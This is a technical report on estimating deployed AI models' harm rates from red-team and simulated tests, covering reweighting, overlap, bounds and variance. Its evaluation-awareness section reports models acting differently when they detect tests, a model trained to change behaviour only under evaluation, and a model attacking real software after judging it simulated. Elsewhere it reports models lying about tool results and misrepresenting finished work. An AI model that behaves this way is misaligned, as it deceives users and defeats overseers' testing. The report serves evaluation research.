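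*Users who adapt* are a problem if X holds only the first message but the judge labels the whole conversation. Two people may open with the same request, but one gives up after a refusal and the other rephrases it ten times. The evaluator can fix this by treating each response as a separate test, with the whole conversation so far as its input. But a user's third message in an old log responds to what the old model wrote, and the user might have written something different to the new model.

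For ordinary chat, this may not matter much. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more than one turn. It probably matters more for jailbreak attempts, where people change their approach after each refusal. For conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, OpenAI tests its models with simulated users who react to each answer. These simulated users are deliberately adversarial, so the results don't estimate a harm rate, but tests with less hostile ones could in principle do so.

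### Models that recognise a test

A model may respond differently to an input that looks like a test. This doesn't break the assumption if X contains everything the model receives, because X then includes any cue that reveals the test, such as an implausible company name. The same model would respond in the same way if a real user sent an identical input. In practice, an embedding may lose these cues, so that the domain classifier cannot distinguish a staged request from a real one. The evaluator then gives the staged request substantial weight, although its risk differs from that of the real request.

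The evidence on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises several experiments that add or remove reasoning about being evaluated. Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that such reasoning makes models take fewer covert actions. Aranguri and Bloom found that it makes the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on the FORTRESS prompt set. But Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found only a limited effect on the benchmark behaviour of open-weight reasoning models. A talk titled *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment that directly changed the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing features associated with fake or suspicious content made the model mention being evaluated less often and misbehave more often.

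These results suggest that safety tests make models look safer than they are, but tests can also make models look less safe. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that models may comply more readily with harmful prompts if there seem to be no real consequences. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which an Anthropic model attacked real people's software during a cybersecurity test. In replications of the test, the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said that its surroundings are simulated.

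The kind of test a model infers may explain some of the disagreement. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, separated two kinds of remark in the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model: that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and that the user was testing its boundaries. On FORTRESS, the model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it made the remark about instructions. Inserting such remarks into its reasoning changed its compliance in the expected direction for 10 of 11 texts. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model's recognizing a test biases the harm rate downwards, or correct for the effect with a fixed factor.

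The evaluator cannot add recognition as another feature by searching the model's reasoning for remarks about tests. These remarks are part of the response, and the unlabelled target inputs have no responses for the domain classifier to compare them with. Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers had trained to add type hints to its Python code only during evaluations. The model sometimes added them without any remark about being evaluated.

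Excluding tests in which a model mentions an evaluation is still a reasonable check. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog uses transcripts without such remarks for its main case studies, but calls this "far from enough". OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and found 53% fewer serious flags for Astra. The reduction was about 57% after excluding tasks in which either model showed signs of recognising an evaluation. The comparison hardly changed, although unspoken recognition could have affected both figures.

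A better fix is to start from real users' inputs, which contain far fewer signs of a test than most written evaluations do. This also removes much of the difference in the mix of inputs, but the evaluator has to generate new responses.

### Old responses and new responses

Reusing old labelled responses takes less work than regenerating them, but the model, system prompt, tools and judge must be effectively the same as in the target deployment. If the evaluator regenerates the responses, whether the covariate shift assumption holds depends on how closely the test set-up reproduces the live product.

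OpenAI's deployment simulation is the most detailed public trial of regeneration. Williams and colleagues sampled user turns uniformly from ChatGPT logs, kept each conversation up to and including that turn (the *prefix*), and had a newer model write the next response. Automatic graders based on GPT-5 Thinking then labelled that response. The unweighted share of responses in each category was the forecast for the new model. After the release, the same graders labelled the new model's real traffic, so a change of grader couldn't explain any difference between the forecast and the outcome.

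The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Around 700,000 came from GPT-5.4's deployment and around 200,000 from each of the earlier deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. The team registered its first forecasts before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, 2026, after the release but one day before looking at the outcomes.

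Most forecasts were fairly close. To measure the error, Williams and colleagues divided the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller, so a forecast that is half or double the actual rate has an error of 2×. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5× across the GPT-5-series deployments. When the actual rate changed by at least 1.5× from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where OpenAI could also make predictions from its Challenging Prompts, the simulation was right about the direction of these changes 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts.

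The *previous-rate baseline*, a simpler forecast, was much harder to beat. It assumes that each rate will be the same as the previous model's, which here means reusing GPT-5.2's labelled responses for GPT-5.4. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 responses.

| Category | Old responses (GPT-5.2 in production) | New responses (GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations) | Actual rate (GPT-5.4 in production) |
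|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and only the new responses showed the increase. For harassment and fabricated facts, the old responses gave the better forecast, because the two models behaved similarly and the simulation had errors of its own. More generally, the simulation gave the better forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5×, but in only three of the other nine.

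The average score is also sensitive to single categories. It measures how probable each forecast made the observed counts, so common kinds of misbehaviour can dominate it. With the fabricated facts category excluded, the simulation would have had the better average. Regeneration may still have an advantage over old labels, but an evaluator who regenerates responses in an imperfect copy of the product can do worse than one who reuses labels from the real product, especially if the model has changed little.

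### Two sources of forecast error

Williams and colleagues then separated the effect of old conversations from the effect of the test set-up. They ran GPT-5.4 a second time, on prefixes from its own deployment. Let A be the rate for GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's prefixes, B the simulated rate on its own prefixes, and C its actual rate in production. Then

A/C = (A/B) × (B/C)

A and B have the same model and set-up, so A/B measures *prefix shift*, the effect of using conversations from the old deployment. B and C have the same model and source of conversations, so B/C measures *environment mismatch*, meaning any difference between the simulation and the live product. The two effects can partly cancel.

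Environment mismatch was the main cause of the largest errors. Without it, the worst error would have been about 2.5×. The worst actual error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, an error of about 21×. Since prefix shift can account for a factor of at most 2.5, the mismatch must account for a factor of at least eight.

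Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between their sampling pipeline and the one in production, which they have since corrected. Tools are a more lasting difficulty, because files and web pages change, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harms that the test is meant to predict. They therefore had another model simulate the tools' results, with access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past results and read-only versions of online services. When the simulator had all these resources, a judge that had to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without them.

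Reweighting can correct only the prefix part of the error. Accurate weights would move the estimate from A towards B, but the gap between B and C would remain. For calculator hacking, an evaluator with perfect weights would still have been wrong by a factor of eight or more. Weighting also needs inputs from the target deployment, which don't exist before release. Evaluators can instead use the most recent conversations, which Williams and colleagues think might have reduced their prefix error.

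This doesn't mean that the mix of inputs is usually a minor problem, because both sets of prefixes came from the same product within four months of each other. In the worked example, the difference in mix alone makes the red team's raw rate 97 times too high, and improving the test environment wouldn't change that. The split of OpenAI's errors is better evidence about the error that remains once the inputs are roughly right.

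If the mismatch affects two models equally, comparing them inside the simulation cancels it out. OpenAI now reports its forecasts partly this way, as a percentage change between two simulated models. An evaluator could apply that change to the old model's production rate. For harassment, simulated GPT-5.4's rate was 3% below simulated GPT-5.2's, so the forecast would be about 54 per 100,000. This is much closer to the actual 63.4 than the direct forecast of 36.5. For non-violent wrongdoing, the same correction would make a good forecast worse, moving it from 12.0 to 8.0 when the actual rate was 11.4. The mismatch evidently doesn't affect every model and category equally.

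The simulation has apparently improved. In July 2026, OpenAI reported a median environment error of 1.2× for disallowed content when it simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own traffic, and most of the errors were consistent with sampling noise. But the pipeline had changed so much that OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against that model's real rates. A median also gives little information about the largest errors, which were the main problem for GPT-5.4.

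### Public conversations without weights

Williams and colleagues also ran the simulation on WildChat. They took 100,000 conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final response. They did not weight the conversations to resemble current ChatGPT traffic. The mean error was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for simulations from recent production data. The simulation also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time.

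An error of 2.44× is small for conversations collected between 2023 and 2024. An important reason is that newer models generated new responses to them, since WildChat's original answers could not have shown how those models behave. Sheahan and Carroll found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a rate similar to that in its own deployment, even though this behavior was new with that model.

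The same comparison gives a rough idea of how much reweighting could have helped. Recent production data should be closer to the target than reweighted WildChat conversations would be, and the error with those data was still 1.75×. Good weights might therefore have removed much of the difference between 2.44× and 1.75×, but probably little of the remaining error.

Outside evaluators usually also have a weaker judge, because they can't see the model's full reasoning. In the paper, hiding the reasoning from the judge raised the mean error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5× to 3.1×, a difference that could be due to chance. The blog post by Sheahan and Carroll reports a rise from 3.6× to 4.0×. Its averages differ because it covers five models (the paper's three plus o3 and GPT-5) and tracks 19 categories. For concealed uncertainty, where the judge has to know what the model really thought, hiding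 the reasoning roughly tripled the error.

The blog post found much larger errors for agentic misbehaviour in six categories, including lying about tools, calculator hacking and misrepresenting finished work. Their "raw" errors were about 37 times as large as those in the other categories. That figure must be on a different scale from the post's averages. These six are among the eight misalignment categories whose mean error was 3.6×, and since no error can be below 1×, a 37-fold gap would make that mean much higher. Larger errors for agentic misbehaviour are still plausible, since WildChat has so few agentic conversations. Weights could make those few count for more, but they couldn't add the kinds of agentic work that people didn't yet give to chatbots in 2023.

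## When the source does not cover the target

WildChat's shortage of agentic conversations violates overlap, the condition that every kind of input in the target also occurs in the source. If a kind of target input is missing from the source, no choice of weights can make up for it, because no test represents it. The source can include inputs unlike any in the target, because those tests get a weight of zero, which wastes them but leaves the estimate correct.

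Suppose the red team in the worked example had sent no ordinary prompts, only 5,000 borderline tests and 4,000 jailbreak attempts. Even with exact weights, the plain average would be 34.5 harms per 100,000 inputs instead of 44, because it omits the 9.5 from ordinary inputs. The self-normalised average would be 690 per 100,000. That is the correct harm rate for the 5% of target inputs that the source covers, but almost 16 times the rate for the whole deployment.

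The average weight reveals the gap because, with exact weights, it equals the share of target inputs that the source covers, which is 0.05 here instead of 1. An evaluator who rescales the weights to average one can no longer see the gap this way. Chen, Goel and colleagues (2022) call such a gap *support shift* in *Mandoline*.

*Strict overlap* is a stronger condition, under which the weights also have an upper limit M:

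w(x) ≤ M for every input x that occurs in the target

In the full example, M is 9.5, the weight of an ordinary prompt. If the red team had sent only ten ordinary prompts among its 10,000 tests, overlap would still hold, but each of the ten would have a weight of 950, and together they would make up 95% of the estimate's total weight. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) distinguishes structural violations, where some cases never occur in the data, from practical ones, where they occur but are very rare. More tests from the same source can fix a practical violation but not a structural one.

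### More features, less overlap

The previous section recommended recording more about each input, so that two inputs with the same record carry the same risk. But a more detailed record also makes it harder to find a source test that matches each target input. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) describes this tension in medical and social research, where investigators compare treated and untreated people. Adjusting for more characteristics makes the comparison fairer, but it also makes it easier to predict who received the treatment, to the point where some kinds of people appear in only one group.

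The effect grows quickly with the number of features, even when no single feature differs much. Suppose the evaluator records independent yes/no features, each true of 60% of target inputs and 40% of source tests. With one feature, the largest weight is 1.5, and the best possible domain classifier is right 60% of the time on a pool with equal numbers from each set. With 20 features, the largest weight is about 3,300 and the classifier is right 81% of the time. With 100 features, the largest weight is about 4 × 10^17 and the classifier is right 98% of the time.

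D'Amour and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the weights must stay within fixed limits, the average difference between the two groups across all recorded features must shrink towards zero as the number of features grows. Their bound, adapted to an upper limit of 100 on the weights, allows 1,000 independent yes/no features to differ by at most 16 percentage points on average, and 10,000 features by at most 5. The bound applies to the populations themselves, so collecting more tests doesn't relax it. Even with a single feature, the density ratio has no upper limit if the feature is normally distributed with the same spread but a different mean in each group.

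The theorem's bound is looser when features largely duplicate each other, because they add little new information. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook that restates the theorem, makes the same point about highly correlated features. The dimensions of an embedding are usually correlated, so 1,024 of them count for fewer than 1,024 independent features. The theorem is also much weaker if the two groups differ only through a simple summary, such as the type of input in the worked example. If the red team and the real users wrote in the same way within each type, the evaluator could record any number of other details and no weight would exceed 9.5. Real red teams probably differ from users in many small ways at once, which is the case the theorem shows to be difficult.

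### When the domain classifier is very accurate

Accuracy close to 100% on held-out inputs is a bad sign in a domain classifier, because it means the source and target inputs have little in common. D'Amour and colleagues show that if every input's probability of coming from the target lies between η and 1 − η, no classifier can be right more than 1 − η of the time. Accuracy above 99% therefore implies that some inputs have a probability below 1% or above 99%.

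The classifier's probabilities for the target inputs are a better guide to coverage than its overall accuracy. If it gives most target inputs a probability near 1 of coming from the target, the source contains almost nothing like them. Accuracy can be high even when the weights give the correct harm rate, as in the worked example, where the classifier is right for 56,500 of the 60,000 pooled inputs, or 94%. Adding many source tests unlike anything in the target would also raise accuracy without affecting the estimate.

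OpenAI's data suggest that standard evaluations do not cover the target. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts and decide whether each came from an evaluation or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations and 5.12% of transcripts from OpenAI's simulated deployment, which starts from real conversations. The model's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

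The detector was a prompted general model, not a domain classifier trained on the two sets, and it saw the responses as well as the inputs. Its verdicts still show how little overlap there may be. Suppose an evaluator used the verdict as the only feature in X. In the group with the lowest detection rate, a private question-answering set, 4 of 360 transcripts passed as real use. Those four would have to represent the 94.6% of production traffic that also passed, with a weight of about 85 each. In the coding benchmark SWE-Bench, no transcript passed, so nothing would represent that traffic. The overlap consisted mostly of production conversations that looked like tests. According to Williams and colleagues, these largely came from users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

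These evaluations covered scheming, reward hacking, coding and exam questions. Plain harmful requests may look less like tests. Devbunova (*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, 2026) trained logistic regressions on the internal activity of an open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to separate benchmark questions from chats. The regressions classified none of the 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as tests. Such prompts therefore lack one obvious difference in format from the target's, but their content can still be very different.

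### Which cues can be left out

If a layout cue separates the two sets but has nothing to do with harm, the evaluator can restore overlap by leaving it out of X. Chen and colleagues give an example with two features. One follows a normal distribution whose mean and spread change between source and target. The other always lies between 0 and 1 in the source and between −1 and 0 in the target, but has no effect on performance. Weights based on both features are zero for every source example, so the estimate is zero whatever the true value is. Using only the relevant feature to compute the weights avoids this problem.

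The cue must be irrelevant in a precise sense: once the other features are known, it must not change the chance of harm. If r(x) is the input without the cue, the condition is

P(Y = 1 | X = x) = P(Y = 1 | r(X) = r(x))

*A First Course in Causal Inference* gives the corresponding result for treatment effects. If the average outcome depends only on a summary of the recorded features, it is enough for the source and target to overlap in that summary.

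Devbunova's experiments show that a classifier can depend heavily on format. After training on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, the regression also flagged as tests 94.5% of chats that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions. Rewriting chats in a formal tone, without the template, had almost no effect. Devbunova then added chats in benchmark format and test questions in conversational form to the training data, so that format no longer predicted the label. The share of rewritten chats flagged as tests fell to 7.2%. A domain classifier could likewise rely on the template when red-team prompts share one.

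The template may also affect harm. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites several studies in which a benchmark's conclusions depended strongly on prompt wording and surface form. Dropping a cue that reveals a test is especially risky, because models sometimes comply more or less often when they recognise that they are being tested.

The evaluator can check whether the format matters by rerunning some source tests with the cue removed. With 400 jailbreak attempts in each format and a success rate of around 10%, the standard error of the difference is about 2 percentage points, so a change from 10% to 4% would be clear. The check is useless for ordinary prompts, because all 1,000 of them would produce only 0.1 harms on average. If the format matters, the evaluator can rewrite all the source tests in the deployment's format and label the new responses. This removes the difference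 in format between the two sets, although the rewriting may change more than the layout.

### Weights that collapse

A classifier can also separate two sets whose relevant features overlap well. Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, simulated two groups that differed in one hidden characteristic but overlapped on it by design. The classifier received only many noisy stand-ins for that characteristic. As the number of stand-ins grew, a larger share of its probabilities fell below 0.03 or above 0.97. Text has the same structure, since most of the words in a long conversation are only weakly related to its risk.

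*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) found an extreme case in embeddings from four safety classifiers, models that label prompts as harmful or harmless. Leong wanted to keep their predictions reliable after the incoming prompts changed. Each prediction was a set of labels that should contain the true label 90% of the time. The share of sets that contain it is called *coverage*. Leong trained a logistic regression to tell old prompts from new ones, used it to weight 300 old prompts with known labels, and clipped the weights to between 0.1 and 10.

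For three of the four safety classifiers, the regression separated old and new prompts perfectly, and nearly every weight fell to the floor of 0.1. This happened with all three changes Leong tested: public jailbreak prompts, paraphrased harmful prompts, and harmful prompts with a suffix optimised to fool a classifier. The weights then had no effect on the relative importance of the old prompts.

The usual warning sign, a low effective sample size, did not appear. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted tests that would be about as informative as the weighted ones, and it was 300 out of 300 because all 300 weights were 0.1. In the worked example, the same collapse would make the self-normalised average equal the raw source rate of 4.25% and the plain average 0.425%, while the true rate is 0.044%. An evaluator can detect the collapse by counting the weights at the floor,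 or by noticing that the average weight is 0.1 instead of 1.

For the fourth safety classifier, a version of DeBERTa, weighting raised coverage most where the effective sample size was smallest, the opposite of what one would expect. Coverage rose by 39 percentage points where the effective sample size was 46, by 16 points where it was 88, and by only 2 points where it was 206. In the last case, 92.7% of the weights were at the floor.

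Leong then reduced the embeddings to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. For the change to public jailbreak prompts, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. The effective sample size fell from 300 to about 20 for Llama Guard and about 85 for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again at 64 dimensions, and both models' weights did at 128. Leong did not measure coverage with reduced embeddings for the other two changes.

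Some of the separation did not come from a change in the prompts. As a control, Leong randomly split unchanged prompts into a pretend source of 300 and target of 200. On embeddings from Text-Moderation, the third collapsed classifier, the regression classified 94% of its training prompts correctly but did barely better than chance on held-out prompts. Even so, 30% of the weights fell to the floor and the effective sample size was 147. With 768 dimensions and 500 prompts, the regression could find differences that existed only by chance. DeBERTa, which also has 768 dimensions, passed the control. Leong did not run the control on Llama Guard or ShieldGemma. Using only held-out predictions guards against this kind of collapse, but it does not help when the source and target really don't overlap.

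The gains in coverage are weaker evidence than the collapse, which doesn't depend on the labels because the regression never used them. All the old prompts with known labels were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so the experiment can't show how well the weights correct a change in inputs alone. Leong also didn't measure the size of the prediction sets, and a set that lists both labels always contains the true one. The same design would fail for a harm rate, since a source with no harmful responses gives an estimate of zero under any weights.

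### Fewer dimensions or hand-made slices

PCA selects dimensions without using any information about harm. If the reduced embedding no longer separates borderline requests from jailbreak attempts, the worked example's estimate is again 246 per 100,000. The error would not be visible in the weights, which would probably look better than before because they would vary less.

Zhang and Cai instead keep a small set of words that help predict both the group and the outcome. Their method then tests whether the remaining errors in the two predictions are related. A clear relationship indicates that the selection has lost something relevant, but finding none doesn't prove that the selection is safe. The theory also suits continuous outcomes better than yes/no labels. For the chat assistant, the larger obstacle is that the source data contain about 425 harms but on average only 0.1 from ordinary prompts,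 so no method could learn from them which words make an ordinary prompt risky.

In Mandoline, a method from Chen and colleagues, the evaluator defines the features by hand as *slicing functions*, which are yes/no rules for how the two sets probably differ, such as whether a photo is blurry or a comment mentions women. Mandoline estimates the density ratio from these slices alone, using a variant of KLIEP. The evaluator can also state how often each rule is wrong, and the method corrects for those errors. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, when Chen and colleagues used labelled source data to estimate a model's accuracy on a target.

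| Change from source to target | No weights | Domain classifier | Mandoline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face photos, from 1% to 30% blurry | 1.74 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Online comments, different mix of groups mentioned | 1.62 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Sentence pairs from more varied genres, three labels | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| Sentence pairs from more varied genres, two labels | 3.0 | 3.7 | 1.6 |

Mandoline did best in three of the four cases. On the sentence pairs with two labels, the domain classifier's weights were worse than no weights. But on the comments, the domain classifier was more accurate, even though Chen and colleagues had created that shift by resampling exactly the groups that the slices described. So when the sets overlap well, hand-made slices aren't always better than a learned representation.

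A harder test shows how much error an incomplete list of slices can cause. The target consisted of sentence pairs that share most of their words. Such pairs are rare in the source, so Chen and colleagues first moved 1% of the target data into it. With one slice for shared words, the average error was 16.9 points. Adding slices for sentence structure, likely labels and the model's uncertainty reduced it to 5.9. It fell to 0.6 only when they added the domain classifier's own output as another slice. In their theory, relevant differences that no slice captures add a bias that more data doesn't reduce.

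When harms are rare, small mistakes in a slice can cause large errors in the estimate. Suppose a keyword rule sorts the chat assistant's inputs into the three types but puts one in ten jailbreak attempts among the borderline requests. The borderline slice then contains 5,400 source tests with 65 harms, a rate of 1.2% instead of 0.5%. Since this slice covers 4.91% of the target, the overall estimate rises from 44 to 78 per 100,000. Mandoline's correction could fix this, but only if the evaluator knew the rule's error rates in both sets. Even the best result in the table has an error of 0.03 percentage points, or 30 per 100,000, which is two thirds of the true harm rate.

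### Trimming changes the question

The evaluator can also exclude inputs that the source doesn't cover by *trimming*, which means dropping inputs whose probability of coming from the target is too close to 0 or 1. Dropping source tests with weights near zero hardly affects the estimate, but dropping target inputs limits the estimate to the inputs that remain. In the example without ordinary prompts, trimming gives 690 per 100,000, which applies to only 5% of the assistant's traffic.

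*A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (2025) explains that researchers studying treatments accept a shift in the target population towards the region of overlap because it avoids extreme weights and so reduces the variance. A treatment's effect among comparable patients can be useful to know. But a harm rate that covers only inputs resembling the red team's tests is much less useful to an operator who is responsible for all inputs.

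Trimming may also leave very few inputs. D'Amour and colleagues show that the share of the pool with probabilities between η and 1 − η is at most the best classifier's error rate divided by η. If that classifier is right 99% of the time, at most 10% of the inputs can have probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. At 99.9% accuracy, the limit is 1%. An evaluator who trims should at least report what share of the target inputs remains and describe the ones dropped.

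### Bounds for the uncovered inputs

Instead of dropping the uncovered inputs, the evaluator can calculate how much harm they could add. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, do this for a related problem, in which an organisation uses records of its past decisions to predict how a different decision rule would perform. They split the quantity of interest into a part that the data can identify and a part that they can't. For the harm rate, this gives

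θ = (sum of P_T(x) μ(x) over covered inputs) + (sum of P_T(x) μ(x) over uncovered inputs)

Weighting estimates the covered part. Since μ(x) lies between 0 and 1, the uncovered part lies between 0 and u, the share of target inputs that the source doesn't cover. Economists call limits of this kind *Manski bounds*. They hold without any assumption about the uncovered inputs except that the harm label is either 0 or 1.

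Suppose 1% of the chat assistant's inputs include a type of attachment that the red team never used, and the other 99% have the usual harm rate of 44 per 100,000. The uncovered inputs could add from 0 to 1,000 harms per 100,000 inputs, so the overall rate lies between about 44 and 1,044. The upper limit is far too high to be useful, even though the source covers 99% of the traffic. If 95% of inputs were uncovered, as in the example without ordinary prompts, they could add up to 95,000.

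A few target tests from the uncovered region reduce the limit sharply. If the evaluator labels 20 random inputs with the new attachment and finds no harm, the exact calculation behind the rule of three gives an upper 95% limit of 13.9% on their harm rate. Because these inputs make up 1% of the traffic, they can add at most about 139 harms per 100,000 inputs at that limit. The evaluator would need about 2,150 random target tests with no harm to get the same limit for the whole deployment from those tests alone.

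The evaluator may already have these 20 tests, since a random set of 2,000 labelled target tests would contain about 20 with the attachment. Further tests are most useful in the same region. If 67 tests there are all harmless, the uncovered inputs could add at most 44 per 100,000, and with 680 the limit falls to 4.4. These limits don't include the uncertainty in the covered part. For 95% confidence in the sum, the evaluator could use 97.5% for each part. With 20 tests, this raises the limit for the uncovered part to 168 per 100,000.

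The calculation also assumes that the evaluator knows which inputs are uncovered. An attachment type is easy to check, but almost every long conversation is unique, so the evaluator needs a rule for when a source test is similar enough. One option is to treat inputs as uncovered if the domain classifier gives them a probability of coming from the target above some cut-off. A lower cut-off makes u larger and the bounds wider, but the result depends less on a few tests with very large weights. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* also gives an interval where data are sparse, even though a point estimate would be possible in principle.

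When no target tests are available, Khan and colleagues tighten the bounds by assuming that risk changes gradually. If the chance of harm changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, then an uncovered input at distance d from a covered one with risk μ has risk at most μ + Ld. Suppose borderline requests have a 0.5% risk, and each input with the new attachment is close enough to one of them that Ld is 2 percentage points. Each such input then has a risk of at most 2.5%, and together they add at most 25 per 100,000 to the overall risk.

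The data can't establish the right value of L in a region without tests, so Khan and colleagues recommend trying several values to see how the bounds change. For language models, even a large value may be too small. Adding a short suffix to a request can turn a refusal into a harmful answer while barely changing the request's topic, so two inputs close together in an embedding can carry very different risks.

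## How much the borrowed tests add

When the source covers the target and the same input carries the same risk in both, the weighted estimate is correct on average, but the estimate from a single set of tests can still be far off. In the worked example, each harmful response to an ordinary input adds 95 per 100,000 to the estimate, more than twice the true rate of 44. The value of the 10,000 red-team tests depends mostly on these responses, which rarely occur in them.

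### The variance of the weighted estimate

The plain average is a mean of n_S independent terms w(x_i)Y_i, so its variance is the variance of one term divided by n_S. Because Y is either 0 or 1, Y² equals Y, and

σ_S² = (1/n_S) × (E_S[w²Y] − θ²)

For a rare harm, θ² is small enough to ignore. One of the two factors of w turns the source average into a target average, which leaves E_T[wY]. This is the harm rate multiplied by w_H, the average weight of the target inputs that draw a harmful response:

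σ_S² ≈ θ × w_H / n_S

Tests taken directly from the target all have a weight of one, so n of them give a variance of about θ/n. The source tests are therefore as precise as n_S/w_H direct tests.

| Type of input | Weight | Harms per 100,000 target inputs | Weight × harms | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.5 | 9.5 | 90.25 | 97.4% |
| Borderline | 0.098 | 24.5 | 2.40 | 2.6% |
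| Jailbreak attempt | 0.0025 | 10 | 0.025 | under 0.1% |
| All | | 44 | 92.7 | 100% |

Here w_H is 92.7/44, or 2.11, so the 10,000 source tests give an estimate about as precise as 4,750 target tests would. Its standard error is 30 per 100,000. Ordinary inputs account for about a fifth of the harm but 97% of the variance, because the red team sent so few of them.

More of the usual red-teaming would hardly help. Doubling the borderline tests and jailbreak attempts would add 9,000 tests but lower the standard error only from 30.4 to 30.2. Adding 1,000 ordinary prompts would lower it to 22.

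The evaluator may underestimate the standard error, because it has to be estimated from the same tests. About 90% of red-team sets like this one would contain no harmful response to an ordinary input. For those sets, the estimate would be around 34.5 per 100,000, and the usual formula would give a standard error of about 5 instead of the true value of 30.

### Effective sample size

Evaluators usually summarise the cost of weighting without looking at the harm labels. If the chance of harm had nothing to do with the weights, every label would have the same variance v, and the variance of the self-normalised average would be v × Σw²/(Σw)². Setting this equal to v/n gives the effective sample size:

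n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

In the worked example, Σw is 10,000 and Σw² is about 90,300, so n_eff is about 1,107. *Beyond IPS* divides n_eff by the number of observations, which gives 0.11 here, and treats a low share as a sign of poor overlap.

For this harm, the source tests are worth 4,750 target tests, more than four times the n_eff of 1,107. With exact weights, n_eff is roughly n_S divided by the average weight of all target inputs, 9.03, but the harm rate depends on the average weight of the harmful ones, 2.11. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) traces the idea to a 1992 definition by Kong, a ratio of two variances that depends on the quantity being averaged, so the same weighted sample can work well for one quantity and very badly for another. The formula above only approximates that ratio, and *A Survey of Monte Carlo Methods for Parameter Estimation* (2021) warns that the two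 can differ substantially. The survey also lists a simpler alternative, the total weight divided by the largest weight, which gives 1,053 here but, like n_eff, ignores the labels.

The error can be in either direction. For a harm that came only from ordinary inputs, such as a subtle mistake in everyday advice, the 10,000 source tests would give the same precision as 1,053 target tests. For a harm that came only from borderline requests, they would give the same precision as about 102,000, because the red team sent such requests ten times as often as real users do. An evaluator who tracks several kinds of harm should therefore calculate the precision separately for each. A high n_eff is not reassuring by itself, because it can result from weights that have all fallen to the same minimum.

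### Capping and flattening the weights

Since a few large weights cause most of the variance, shrinking them reduces it. *Clipping* replaces each weight w with the smaller of w and a cap c. *Flattening* raises each weight to a power k between 0 and 1, which moves all the weights towards one. Setting k to 1 leaves the weights unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes the weighting. Both methods add bias because they make the reweighted source resemble the target less closely.

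The table shows the expected estimate ± its approximate standard error in the worked example, both per 100,000 inputs. The true rate is 44 per 100,000.

| Weights | Effective sample size | Plain average | Self-normalised average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1,107 | 44 ± 30 | 44 ± 30 |
| Capped at 5 | 1,208 | 39.5 ± 17 | 72 ± 30 |
| Capped at 1 | 2,147 | 35.5 ± 6 | 237 ± 39 |
| Raised to the power 0.9 | 1,173 | 57 ± 25 | 69 ± 30 |
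| Raised to the power 0.5 | 2,350 | 281 ± 21 | 580 ± 45 |

Clipping biases the plain average downwards, because harms from ordinary inputs count for less. It biases the self-normalised average upwards, because the total weight also falls, and in this example it doesn't reduce that average's standard error. Flattening raises both averages. A power of 0.5 increases the weight of jailbreak attempts from 0.0025 to 0.05, and this weight applies to about 400 harms. The effective sample size rises in every row, even where the estimate is several times too high.

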